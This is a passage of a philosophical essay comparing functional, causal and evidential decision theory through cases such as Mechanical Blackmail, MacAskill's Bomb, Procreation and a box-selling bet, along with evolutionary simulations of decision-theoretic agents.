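When the correspondence is real, this calculation values refusal using the probabilities from before the letter came. The four steps don't specify this. If Fiona instead conditioned on the letter throughout, refusing would always cost $1,000,000 and she would pay. The designer's remarks support both approaches. The designer says that when others try to extort the agent through predictions, she ignores the correspondence and defaults to CDT, which in Mechanical Blackmail means paying. Elsewhere, in a comparison with ransomware, the designer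 describes refusal as a loss the agent must accept to have a winning policy.

Carl can also accept every test in the second step and still reject the third step. The tests may convince him that his decision and the prediction will match, but they don't show that he should evaluate his decision as if it set the prediction, which is what he and Fiona disagree about. Pragmatic FDT assumes that he should and gives better instructions for when to apply that assumption.

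### Could the reader of the letter be a simulation?

If the blackmailer predicts by simulation, there may be a reason to refuse that doesn't require FDT. Dxu's argument that the person holding the letter may be only hypothetical comes close to it. Dxu's underlying point was that an outcome can depend on something that never happens. For example, if a forecaster pays you $500 because he predicts that you would beat a champion at chess, the payment depends on a game that nobody plays. Schwarz was sure that he was real, but he didn't dispute that outcomes can depend on such things. He thinks, however, that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it.

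The argument is easier to assess if the simulation is a conscious being who seems to be reading a letter and can't tell that she is simulated. Her decision then has an ordinary causal effect on whether the real person gets a letter, so even a follower of CDT has to take that effect into account. This requires a very detailed simulation, which a blackmailer doesn't create just by noticing that her victim looks nervous. The reader must also care what happens to the real person, because someone who cares only about her own future gains nothing from sparing somebody else a letter.

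Suppose that Carl meets these conditions, has credence *s* that he is the simulation, and expects the real person to pay if threatened. If he is simulated and refuses, no letter goes out, apart from a rare false alarm that makes almost no difference here. If he is simulated and pays, the real person gets a letter and loses *c*. If he is real, refusing costs *D* and paying costs *c*. His expected utilities are therefore

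$$EU(\text{refuse}) = -(1-s)\,D$$

$$EU(\text{pay}) = -s\,c - (1-s)\,c = -c$$

Carl refuses only if *s* exceeds 1 − *c*/*D*, or 99.9%. With one simulated reader for each real one, *s* is about 50%, and refusing has an expected cost of $500,000. A thousand simulated readers would raise *s* just above the threshold, but adding simulations can also reduce the influence of each. If the blackmailer follows the majority and Carl expects the others to pay, his refusal changes nothing and he should still pay. With a thousand simulations, he would refuse only if a single refusal were enough to deter her.

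The result is very different if Carl expects to refuse. His simulation then refuses too, so real letters are rare. For every 10,000 such people, there are 10,000 simulated readers and about one real reader, which makes *s* about 99.99%. Paying also becomes far more dangerous if he is simulated, because it would bring a letter to a real person who is going to refuse it. The expected utilities are now

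$$EU(\text{refuse}) = -s\,aD - (1-s)\,D \approx -\$200$$

$$EU(\text{pay}) = -s\,D - (1-s)\,c \approx -\$999{,}900$$

So Carl refuses, as he expected to. But if he had expected to pay, *s* would have been about 50%, paying would have been the better choice, and he would have paid. If he is unsure what he will do, CDT recommends refusing once his probability of refusal is above a threshold just under 50%, and paying below it. CDT can therefore recommend different acts to two people in exactly the same position, depending on what each expected to do at the start.

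Schwarz is certain that he is real, so *s* is zero, and a follower of CDT should then pay, whatever he had expected. Among Carl's 10,000 refusers, the one who really gets a letter is 99.99% confident that he is a simulation, and he is ruined because he is wrong. If he could discover that he was real, he would pay the $1,000, whereas Fiona would still refuse.

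## Can it be right to choose a certain loss because it was improbable beforehand?

When Fiona refuses to pay, she knowingly loses $1,000,000 that she could have kept by paying $1,000. Schwarz objects that, once she has the letter, she can no longer choose to be left alone.

Fiona agrees that she can't choose not to be blackmailed. To conclude that she should pay, Schwarz needs a further premise about which outcomes an agent may consider. It might be that she may consider only outcomes she can still bring about. That would also rule out taking one box in Newcomb's original problem, since nobody can put a million dollars into a sealed box by choosing it. Schwarz would welcome this result, but Eve wouldn't. A weaker premise is that an agent may not consider outcomes she already knows she has missed. Eve can accept that, since she takes one box only when she can't see what is in it.

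Carl and Eve can therefore both use the weaker premise against Fiona. MacAskill designed a case that makes it very hard to deny.

### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted the agent would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

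Carl and Eve pay the $100 and live. Under FDT, the agent should take Left, because if her decision procedure output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "Left" too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100. MacAskill considers this recommendation far less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

The case has the same structure as Mechanical Blackmail.

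| | Mechanical Blackmail | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap option | Pay $1,000 | Take Right for $100 |
| Ruinous option | Refuse and lose $1,000,000 | Take Left and burn to death |
| Sign that the predictor expected the cheap option | The letter | The bomb and the note |
| What the predictor does if she expects the ruinous option | Sends nothing | Leaves Left empty |
| Chance that she makes this mistake about someone who would choose the ruinous option | 0.09% | 1 in 10²⁴ |

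Bomb removes some of the reasons to refuse a blackmailer. The predictor is dead and gains nothing from the $100, so the agent isn't giving in to anyone by paying it, and she can't deter anyone by refusing. The sum is a little odd, because the last person in the universe has nobody to pay and nothing to buy, so it has to stand for some small loss that she would mind.

### The price of taking Left

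Let *L* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death. If the predictor errs equally often about both kinds of people, the average costs of the two policies before the prediction are

$$\text{Left: } 10^{-24}\,L \qquad\qquad \text{Right: } (1-10^{-24})\times\$100 \approx \$100$$

Right costs very slightly less than $100 because the predictor occasionally errs about someone who would pay, and that person finds Left empty and can take it for free. Taking Left is the better policy unless *L* exceeds about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. If *L* is $10 million, that policy costs a millionth of a billionth of a cent.

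The result changes if death is infinitely bad for Fiona. Any chance of death, however small, then has infinite expected disutility. If Right carries no risk of death, Fiona takes Right as well, and Bomb is no longer a case where she burns by following FDT.

This reply creates new problems for a defender of FDT. In real life every option carries some risk of death, so they would all have the same infinitely bad expected value and she couldn't rank them. She might instead compare the risks of death first and consider money only to break ties, but then she would give up everything she owns to lower her risk by one in a trillion trillion. In any case, a critic can replace death with a large finite loss, as in Mechanical Blackmail, and the objection still applies.

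### Taking a risk and going through with it

One reader of MacAskill's post complained that Bomb exploits a bias. The reader thought most people wouldn't press a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. If so, they are overrating the danger, since someone who had pressed it every second since the Big Bang would have had only about one chance in two million of burning to death.

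But Carl and Eve would press the button too. They accept tiny risks of catastrophe for small gains, as everyone does who crosses a road to go shopping. They disagree with Fiona about whether to go through with an option after learning that this time it leads to the catastrophe.

To show the difference, the button can be changed so that after Fiona presses it, a screen shows whether she is about to burn. If she is, she can cancel for $100. Fiona cancels, like everyone else. Her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × $100 if she plans to cancel and 10⁻²⁴ × *L* if she doesn't. Her plan doesn't affect how often the screen shows that she is about to burn. In Bomb, her plan greatly affects how often she faces a bomb, because the predictor leaves bombs almost exclusively for people who would pay to avoid them.

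*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 reply to MacAskill, overlooks this difference. It argues that Left is the right choice because people who would take it almost never see a bomb. It quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill to someone who sees a plane crash and calls the passengers morons for boarding. Vaniver thinks we should judge the passengers by what they knew when they boarded, and FDT by all the cases where it saves $100. Demski makes a similar comparison with a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that making it was irrational.

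Both comparisons fit the button better than they fit Bomb. The passengers and the gambler chose before they knew the result, while the agent in Bomb chooses after seeing it. She is more like a passenger at the gate who knows that her plane will crash and can stay behind for $100. Nobody would argue that she should board because most planes land safely. For the cases to match, a saboteur would have to target almost only the planes of people who would stay behind if warned. Whether she should board in that case is no easier to answer than the original question.

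The charge that MacAskill has picked out the one failure is also weak because he is asking what one person should do, not how FDT usually turns out. A theory of choice has to cover her decision even if few people will ever face it, and FDT recommends that she take Left. A defender therefore has to argue that this is a good recommendation, as the 2021 reply does, and can't dismiss the case as too rare to matter.

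The reader who mentioned the button suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time. Always taking Left then costs $10 on average, and always taking Right costs $99. If Fiona follows the first policy and sees that Left carries the fine, she still takes Left and loses $1,000 when she could have lost $100. This looks strange but not horrifying, so the bias may explain much of the reaction to Bomb. The objection remains, though, because she still knowingly takes the worse of two certain results.

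### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill also has a five-step argument that doesn't rely on anyone's reaction to the bomb. It rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

1. If an agent is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each option would yield, she should take the option that yields most.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that she will burn if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right.
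3. She would rather lose $100 than burn.
4. She should therefore take Right.
5. Under FDT she should take Left, so FDT is wrong.

The third step is part of the story, and the fourth follows from the first three. The points still open to question are the principle itself, whether she is certain, and whether FDT has her take Left.

One might object to the second step that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the physical world. MacAskill answers that, on some views of evidence, an agent gives probability 1 to whatever belongs to her evidence, which could include the bomb in front of her. He also says one could write very similar principles for near-certainty, though he doesn't write one. A natural version is that an agent should take the option that looks best if she is nearly certain what each option would yield and the remaining possibilities are too unlikely to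 change which option has the higher expected value.

This weaker principle is enough for his purpose. If *L* is $10 million, the agent could reasonably take Left only if she thought the chance of burning was below one in 100,000, and nobody who sees a live bomb in the box should think it is that low.

Doubts about the predictor don't help her either. Another reader pointed out that if you see the bomb, you are more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to be the victim of its one error in a trillion trillion. That is surely true of anyone who was going to take Left, but the bomb is there whichever explanation is correct. Such doubts matter more to Fiona. As with the $1 demand, she would take the cheap option if she had thought beforehand that there was more than a one in 100,000 chance that the predictor plants bombs for everybody.

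Demski raises, but doesn't press, a different difficulty about certainty. An agent who was certain of everything would also be certain which box she was going to take, and would have nothing left to decide. MacAskill can avoid this because his principle requires certainty only about the state of the world and the payoff of each option.

The dispute is over the first step. MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain of the outcomes doesn't need expected utility theory and should simply take whichever option yields most. One commenter replied that he was assuming CDT is correct. That isn't quite right, since Eve follows the same principle and rejects CDT. But he does assume that an agent should judge her options by everything she knows when she chooses, which Fiona denies. The principle is therefore no more neutral than the verdict about blackmail, though it is much harder to give up because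 it seems obvious before anyone mentions bombs or predictors.

Vaniver tries to make it less obvious with a bet. A good predictor offers you a fair coin toss that pays you $2 if you win and costs you $1 if you lose. You can back out after losing, but she pays you after a win only if she predicts that you would have paid after a loss. The bet affects nothing else in your life. Someone who would pay makes 50 cents on average, and someone who would back out makes nothing.

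Now suppose you have lost the bet. Paying costs you $1 and backing out costs nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should back out. Vaniver thinks the principle looks bad here, and many people who honour their debts would agree. The stipulation that nothing else depends on the bet is meant to rule out reputation as a reason to pay.

Other commenters mention a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert, and a selfish driver who reads people well will take you to town only if he foresees that you will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once you are in town, paying is a certain loss. Guaranteed Payoffs again implies that you should keep the money, but the driver leaves people in the desert if he foresees that they would keep it.

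Paying the driver seems much more sensible than taking the bomb, and one likely reason is the size of the stakes. The traveller gives up $1,000 to be the kind of person who gets out of the desert alive, while the agent in Bomb gives up her life to be the kind of person who usually saves $100. Guaranteed Payoffs does not account for this difference, since it forbids every certain loss that could be avoided. Fiona multiplies the larger loss by the predictor's error rate, which makes even death negligible. Someone who would pay the driver and also take Right needs another principle, and neither side in this exchange offers one.

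### Prior expected utility

Demski would keep the principle only for problems that involve no uncertainty from the start. He judges a choice by its prior expected utility, using the probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate is one of these probabilities, so he counts the policy of taking Left as having almost no expected loss. By this standard, Carl and Eve are the ones who fail to maximise utility.

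In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill finds it striking that the paper on FDT never mentions this standard. He also offers a counterexample in which you are choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. You used to think you preferred avocado, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Your earlier probabilities favor avocado, but you should obviously take the hummus.

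Demski answers that the standard applies to policies. Suppose you initially think there is a 70% chance that you'll prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. The prior expected utility is 0.7 for always taking avocado, 0.3 for always taking hummus, and 1 for taking whichever you turn out to prefer. So by your earlier probabilities, the best policy has you take hummus if you discover that you prefer it.

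He is right about the sandwiches, and a formula shows why Bomb is different. If *π* is a policy, *o* is something the agent might observe, and *π*(*o*) is what the policy has her do when she observes it, then

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\,U(\pi(o),\,o)$$

With the sandwiches, the chance of each observation is the same under every policy, so she can maximize each term separately by choosing the best act given what she has learned. In Bomb, changing *π*(bomb) from Right to Left lowers her chance of seeing a bomb from nearly 1 to 10⁻²⁴. The total improves even though the change makes her much worse off whenever she does see a bomb.

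Demski has shown that Fiona doesn't foolishly ignore evidence. But Carl and Eve can accept this whole calculation. They deny that a policy's total over all observations should decide what to do after one of those observations has occurred.

Demski also describes the dispute in terms of game theory, where a strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. FDT's recommendation corresponds to the strategy with the best expected result from the beginning. Carl's recommendation comes from also requiring the plan to be best from every later point, including points it almost never reaches. The disagreement is then about whether to impose this requirement.

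### How did she come to be in the room?

Demski anticipates the objection that he is changing the problem, since MacAskill describes it from the point of view of someone who already sees the bomb. He replies that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into the situation, which he calls the construction. He would then judge agents by how well they do under that construction.

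In Bomb, the predictor's procedure determines whether Left contains a bomb. If she applies it to a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one of them burns and the others pay nothing. If she applies it to people who would take Right, nearly all of them pay $100.

Under Demski's rule, two identical rooms can be different problems. Suppose a careless demolition crew left a bomb in the Left box, and the only other box, Right, costs $100. Carl and Eve see no difference between this and MacAskill's case, because the options and their results are the same. Fiona takes Right here because nobody predicted her choice, but she takes Left if the predictor planted the bomb. Demski accepts this and says that the two are radically different problems under FDT.

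In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one participant thinks Bomb misleads people who don't already know theories like FDT, because they assume the situation described is real. For a follower of FDT, the participant says, whether it ever becomes real depends on her policy. Another participant asks what the thought experiment could be about if the situation isn't supposed to be real.

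The second participant has the stronger argument, at least for Bomb, because the predictor in that problem is fallible, so someone who would take Left can still see a real bomb.

The demand for a construction makes sense for an engineer, who has to know how often her program will end up in the room before she can choose how it should behave there. It is less convincing as a limit on what a person may ask, because someone could wake up in front of the boxes with no idea how she got there and still have to take one.

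### What did the simulation see?

The fifth step of MacAskill's argument, that under FDT the agent should take Left, depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left. MacAskill doesn't specify this, and one commenter asks about it.

Anyone who saw an empty box would take it rather than pay $100, so the predictor expects everybody to take Left and plants bombs only by mistake. The prediction doesn't depend on how the agent would respond to a bomb. Whatever her policy, she sees one in one case out of 10²⁴, and then Left kills her and Right costs $100. Fiona therefore takes Right, as Carl and Eve do.

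If the simulated agent saw a bomb, her response to it determines whether the real agent sees one, so Fiona takes Left. MacAskill must intend this reading. Mechanical Blackmail doesn't have this ambiguity, because the blackmailer explicitly predicts what the victim would do on receiving a letter.

Another commenter suspects that the setup is circular. The predictor has to know whether the agent will see the note before she can predict the response to it, but what she writes in the note depends on her prediction. She can avoid this by always showing the simulated agent a bomb and a note, and leaving them for the real agent only if the simulated one takes Right. The note that the simulated agent reads then describes a prediction the predictor has not yet made.

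If the simulation is conscious, the second step is also affected, because an agent who might be the simulation isn't certain that taking Left will burn her. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore doesn't apply until she is certain she is real. As in blackmail, though, this doubt gives her a reason to take the ruinous option only if she cares about the real agent. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right unless she is certain she is simulated.

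The commenter who raised the ambiguity thinks UDT can't give this answer. A follower of UDT ranks complete histories of the world, and nothing in such a history marks one person as "me", so she has to care about her copies. Another participant replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but said that this person never did bind herself, and that taking Right is now rational by her own values. This is Schwarz's objection to Fiona, applied to a case where the agent doesn't know whether she is real.

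### Which earlier standpoint?

Fiona's defenders all rely on probabilities from before the letter or the bomb appeared. But there are many such earlier standpoints, and the best policy isn't the same from all of them.

The setup of Mechanical Blackmail gives the victim a standpoint from which she knows the blackmailer's rule and error rates, but not whether a letter has come. A real victim might first learn of the blackmailer from the letter, so she would never have known the rule without also knowing about the threat. To take that standpoint, she would have to set aside the letter's arrival while keeping what she has learned about the rule. In Bomb, the predictor may have died before the agent was born, so no moment in the agent's life would come before the prediction.

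She could use a standpoint she once actually held, such as her beliefs at fifteen. But perhaps at fifteen she was convinced that blackmailers always bluff. She would have chosen to refuse then, for a bad reason, and it is hard to see why that choice should bind her now. If she corrects her old mistakes, she has to use knowledge she gained later. She then needs a reason to include that knowledge but leave out the news that she is being blackmailed.

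Going back further, to before she knew which problems she would face, creates another difficulty. Schwarz's 2022 post on binding considers someone who wants to commit in advance to taking one box if they ever face Newcomb's problem. They might instead face what Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, where the boxes look the same but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, so people who would take one box in the original get $1,000, while people who would take two get $1,001,000.

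Suppose both predictors are infallible, and that *r* is the probability of facing the Revenge case and 1 − *r* that of facing the original. The expected values of the two dispositions are

$$\text{One box in the original: } (1-r)\times\$1{,}000{,}000 + r\times\$1{,}000$$

$$\text{Two boxes in the original: } (1-r)\times\$1{,}000 + r\times\$1{,}001{,}000$$

Taking one box is the better disposition only if *r* is below about 49.97%. Schwarz thinks we have no idea which case is more likely. A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that people reward trustworthy characters all the time and that vengeful demons are rare. That seems plausible for ordinary life, but it makes the choice of disposition depend on the kind of world one lives in. Someone who already knows that she faces the original problem doesn't need to estimate *r*.

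The same thing can happen with blackmail if there is also a patron who gives $1,000 to everyone who would pay a blackmailer. If both the patron and the blackmailer predict perfectly, a disposition to refuse saves Fiona $1,000 when she meets the blackmailer and loses her $1,000 when she meets the patron. She should therefore be someone who pays if she thinks she is more likely to meet the patron, but someone who refuses if she knows she will meet the blackmailer.

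If the blackmailer makes rare mistakes, Fiona may learn from a single letter both that she is dealing with the blackmailer and that the blackmailer has threatened her. To refuse, she has to decide as if she knew the first fact but not the second. The standard examples already separate the two facts, but a real victim would need a rule for separating them herself.

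## By what measure do people who refuse do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility than followers of CDT or EDT. Schwarz replies that this would be somewhat interesting if true, but that whether it is true depends on how one measures success. In Mechanical Blackmail, FDT's followers do better by one sensible measure and worse by another.

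### Two million people

Suppose the blackmailer considers a million people who would refuse and a million who would pay. She threatens every payer and one refuser in 10,000. As usual, giving in to a threat costs $1,000 and refusing one costs $1,000,000.

| | Refusers | Payers |
|---|---|---|
| People she considers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who get a letter | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Total loss | $100 million | $1 billion |
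| Average loss among everyone | $100 | $1,000 |
| Average loss among people with a letter | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Fiona can correctly point out that refusers lose a tenth as much as payers on average, and that a randomly chosen refuser would be better off than a randomly chosen payer 99.99% of the time. Carl can also correctly point out that among people who have a letter, every payer is $999,000 better off than every refuser.

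Yudkowsky and Soares define "utility achieved" as the utility they would expect an agent to get, on average, if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. That is clear enough for Newcomb's problem, where everyone faces the boxes. In blackmail, it depends on when the dilemma begins. Refusing costs $100 on average if it begins when the blackmailer considers whether to blackmail her, but $1,000,000 every time if it begins when she opens the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares use the earlier starting point in their calculations, but they ask the reader what to do after receiving the letter.

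In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging a theory by the utility it brings, but finds it unclear whether FDT's proponents mean to assess acts, agents or decision procedures. He also thinks that FDT does very poorly on any precise version of this measure. That goes too far, since the average loss among everyone the blackmailer considers targeting is a precise measure, and people who refuse do better by it.

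### Whom to count

Schwarz grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on a population average. In a 2019 comment under his post, he says he doesn't consider this an adequate test. He would rather compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is the better one.

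Comparing people in the same position makes sense. Doctors compare treatments among equally sick patients, because otherwise a treatment given to healthier patients would look better than it was. Similarly, refusers as a group look good because hardly any of them face a threat.

But refusers seldom get letters precisely because they would refuse, so their good luck doesn't distort the comparison. Leaving out the 999,900 who never heard from the blackmailer is like judging a vaccine only by the vaccinated people who caught the disease. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares count how often each kind of agent gets into trouble. Carl can accept the vaccine analogy and still say that a patient who has already caught the disease should take the medicine.

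Schwarz is willing to count these effects when they result from the agent's own dispositions. That amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the most utility over its lifetime. He doubts that the answer is always FDT. Somebody might punish agents who use FDT by offering them only bad options, while giving followers of CDT excellent ones.

The engineer could also keep CDT and change what the agent wants. Suppose she makes Carl so vengeful that ruining the blackmailer is worth more than $999,000 to him. He then refuses every demand, the blackmailer foresees this, and Carl's average loss in money is $100, the same as Fiona's. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. He concedes that purely selfish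 agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT.

### Fair problems

No theory of choice does best everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It usually gives terrible results. Its followers would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but nobody would conclude from this that people should choose alphabetically.

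"Functional Decision Theory" therefore limits its claim to what it calls fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A predictor may reward or punish people for what they will do, but not for how they decide to do it. The problem would be unfair if a blackmailer scanned Carl's brain and threatened him because he followed CDT. The Mechanical Blackmailer cares only whether her target would pay, so a stubborn man who had never heard of decision theory would escape her as often as Fiona does.

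The definition needs a small change to cover even this case, because most refusers never get a letter and so never act in the dilemma. The version of the paper that Schwarz refereed refers to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior", which would include what a refuser would have done if they had received one.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat fairness as an informal notion that still needs a precise definition. They say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival, but they describe a dilemma that shows how hard fairness is to define. In it, someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anybody who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve may win.

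The game seems to meet the definition. If Fiona's copy takes the left-hand door, anyone who takes that door is punished and anyone who takes the other isn't, whatever theory they follow. Yet the game is rigged against Fiona, because if her decision procedure had chosen the other door, the copy would have too. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes whoever acts like a copy of Carl. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

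Schwarz objects that the definition also assumes what it should prove, because it doesn't specify what "depends" means. If an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence about it, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will say that this is the right standard. A follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what the agent gets also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. The same goes for blackmail and the letter. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he considers it peculiar and tailored to FDT.

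The other side makes a similar accusation. Defenders of CDT often say that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational. Both complaints are only partly right, because one can describe the class of problems neutrally as those where a predictor responds to what the agent would do in that very problem. The remaining dispute is over why average success in that class should decide which choices are rational.

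### Procreation

Schwarz describes a case where followers of FDT seem to do much worse. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children.

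Suppose a childless life is worth 10, a miserable life with children 1, and never existing 0. Fiona thinks there is a 5% chance that she would have existed even if FDT had recommended against children. She therefore values staying childless at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and having children at 1, so she has children, although she already exists and could have had the life worth 10. Carl, who has the same kind of father, stays childless and gets the life worth 10.

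Fiona's own disposition had no influence on her father. She has to imagine him choosing differently only because FDT requires her to suppose that FDT in general has a different output. If she supposed only that she was the kind of person who stays childless, she could hold his choice fixed and stay childless.

Defenders of FDT reply that the case is unfair because the father follows FDT whatever theory his child follows. He is in effect a copy of Fiona but not of Carl, as in the game with the doors. In a fairer version, each father follows the same theory as his child. All of 100 possible children of FDT fathers then exist, each with a life worth 1, while only five of 100 possible children of CDT fathers exist, each with a life worth 10. The FDT group has the higher average if we count everyone who might have existed (1 against 0.5), but the CDT group does if we count only those who exist.

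This resembles the two averages in blackmail, but counting everyone is much harder to justify in Procreation, because someone who was never born can't be badly off, whereas a refuser who never gets a letter is a real person who has kept her money. That supports Schwarz's remark that he can't see even a meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in Procreation.

The commenter artifax had argued that the case is impossible if sons always choose as their fathers did. The first ancestor would have had no such father to consider, so he would have stayed childless and the family would never have begun. Schwarz answered that, as with blackmail, the link between a father's choice and his son's is only probable.

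### Newcomb's Revenge

In Newcomb's Revenge, the demon gives the million to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned a mind reader who does this as an example of punishing people for their behaviour in a different problem, so the case is unfair by their definition. Schwarz doesn't see why. The two cases look completely analogous to him, since the original demon favours people disposed to take one box and the new one favours people disposed to take two.

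The original problem and the Revenge case differ in one respect that doesn't depend on FDT. In the original problem, people who take one box are mostly rich and people who take two are mostly poor. In the Revenge case everybody takes both boxes, so their choices don't distinguish the rich from the poor. But this is a difference in what the act is evidence for, and a follower of CDT can reply that the act doesn't put any money in the box in either case.

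One reply is that such demons are rare in ordinary life. Schwarz answers that this may rely on too simple a measure of utility, such as money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the other person, so many everyday situations that look like Newcomb problems may not be.

### A bet that Carl loses

Followers of CDT end up with less money in Newcomb's problem than people who take only one box, and the usual defense is that they made the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a bet where that defense doesn't apply, because a follower of CDT could keep their money by declining the bet.

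A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and Carl may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and Carl has no way of choosing at random. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so on average he loses

$$\$1 - 0.25 \times \$3 = \$0.25$$

Eve and Fiona buy nothing. Carl buys a box, because he treats the contents as independent of his choice. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, and likewise for the second:

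$$P(\text{money in 1}) + P(\text{money in 2}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

At least one box must therefore have a 50% or higher chance of containing $3. Carl values that box at $1.50 or more, so he expects a profit of at least 50 cents. As soon as he buys it, he realises that it is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

Unlike the blackmail result, this one doesn't depend on whom one counts, because everyone gets the same offer and sees the same closed boxes. Carl also does worse when compared only with people whose boxes have the same contents. Suppose 1,000 buyers like him split evenly between the two boxes, and the seller, when wrong, always predicts the other box. For 500 of them, only the second box contains money. Of those, 375 bought the first box and lost $1 each, while 125 bought the second and gained $2 each. They lost an average of 25 cents, while anyone who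 declined the same pair of boxes lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the bet into a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets Carl pay 20 cents to cancel the offer. He knows he would buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

### Replies on Carl's behalf

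Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several defenses of CDT, including the claim that nobody could predict Carl well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, and Carl will still expect a profit of at least 5 cents but lose 5.5 cents on average.

Carl might toss a coin to decide, which would fit Schwarz's argument that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise. An unpredictable coin would defeat the original bet. But the seller can respond by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss one, which gives Carl a causal reason not to randomise.

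Carl could also defend his inconsistency between Monday and Tuesday by pointing out that he already changes his mind about binding himself in Newcomb's problem. But he changes his mind there only because he loses his influence over the prediction, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The single bet also loses him money without any change of mind.

Other defences modify CDT. Jeffrey requires that an agent still prefer an option after supposing that he has chosen it. This rules out all three options, since even someone who expects to decline should think both boxes are probably full. If Carl follows the plan he would have made on Monday, he saves the 20 cents but still takes the loss on a single bet. A more promising idea is to let him consider several sets of probabilities at once and judge each option by the least favourable set. For each box, at least one set makes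 it probably empty, so he declines, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

This modified Carl would also pay the blackmailer, because once the letter arrives he has no uncertainty to be cautious about. Eve declines the bet and pays the blackmailer too. The bet is strong evidence against the standard form of CDT, but one can accept that evidence without agreeing that Fiona should refuse to pay.

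### FDT in an evolutionary setting

Another way to compare decision theories is to have agents that follow them compete. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations of agents that played a game repeatedly. After each generation, high-scoring agents were more likely to be copied and low-scoring agents were more likely to be removed.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mutual cooperation earned 7 points each and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector earned 10 and the cooperator 1. The 10,000 players were FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stood in for CDT agents. Each player saw a signal that identified the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time.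 FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they averaged 6.8 points, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents.

Another was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. Topper's formulas give FDT agents an average of 9,910 and CDT agents an average of 1,100, and FDT quickly took over. When the prizes and accuracies were random, FDT took over in three of six runs.

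In the remaining game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents did better at first, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper acknowledges that the CDT agents in this game were rather shallow, because they ignored one another when estimating the average.

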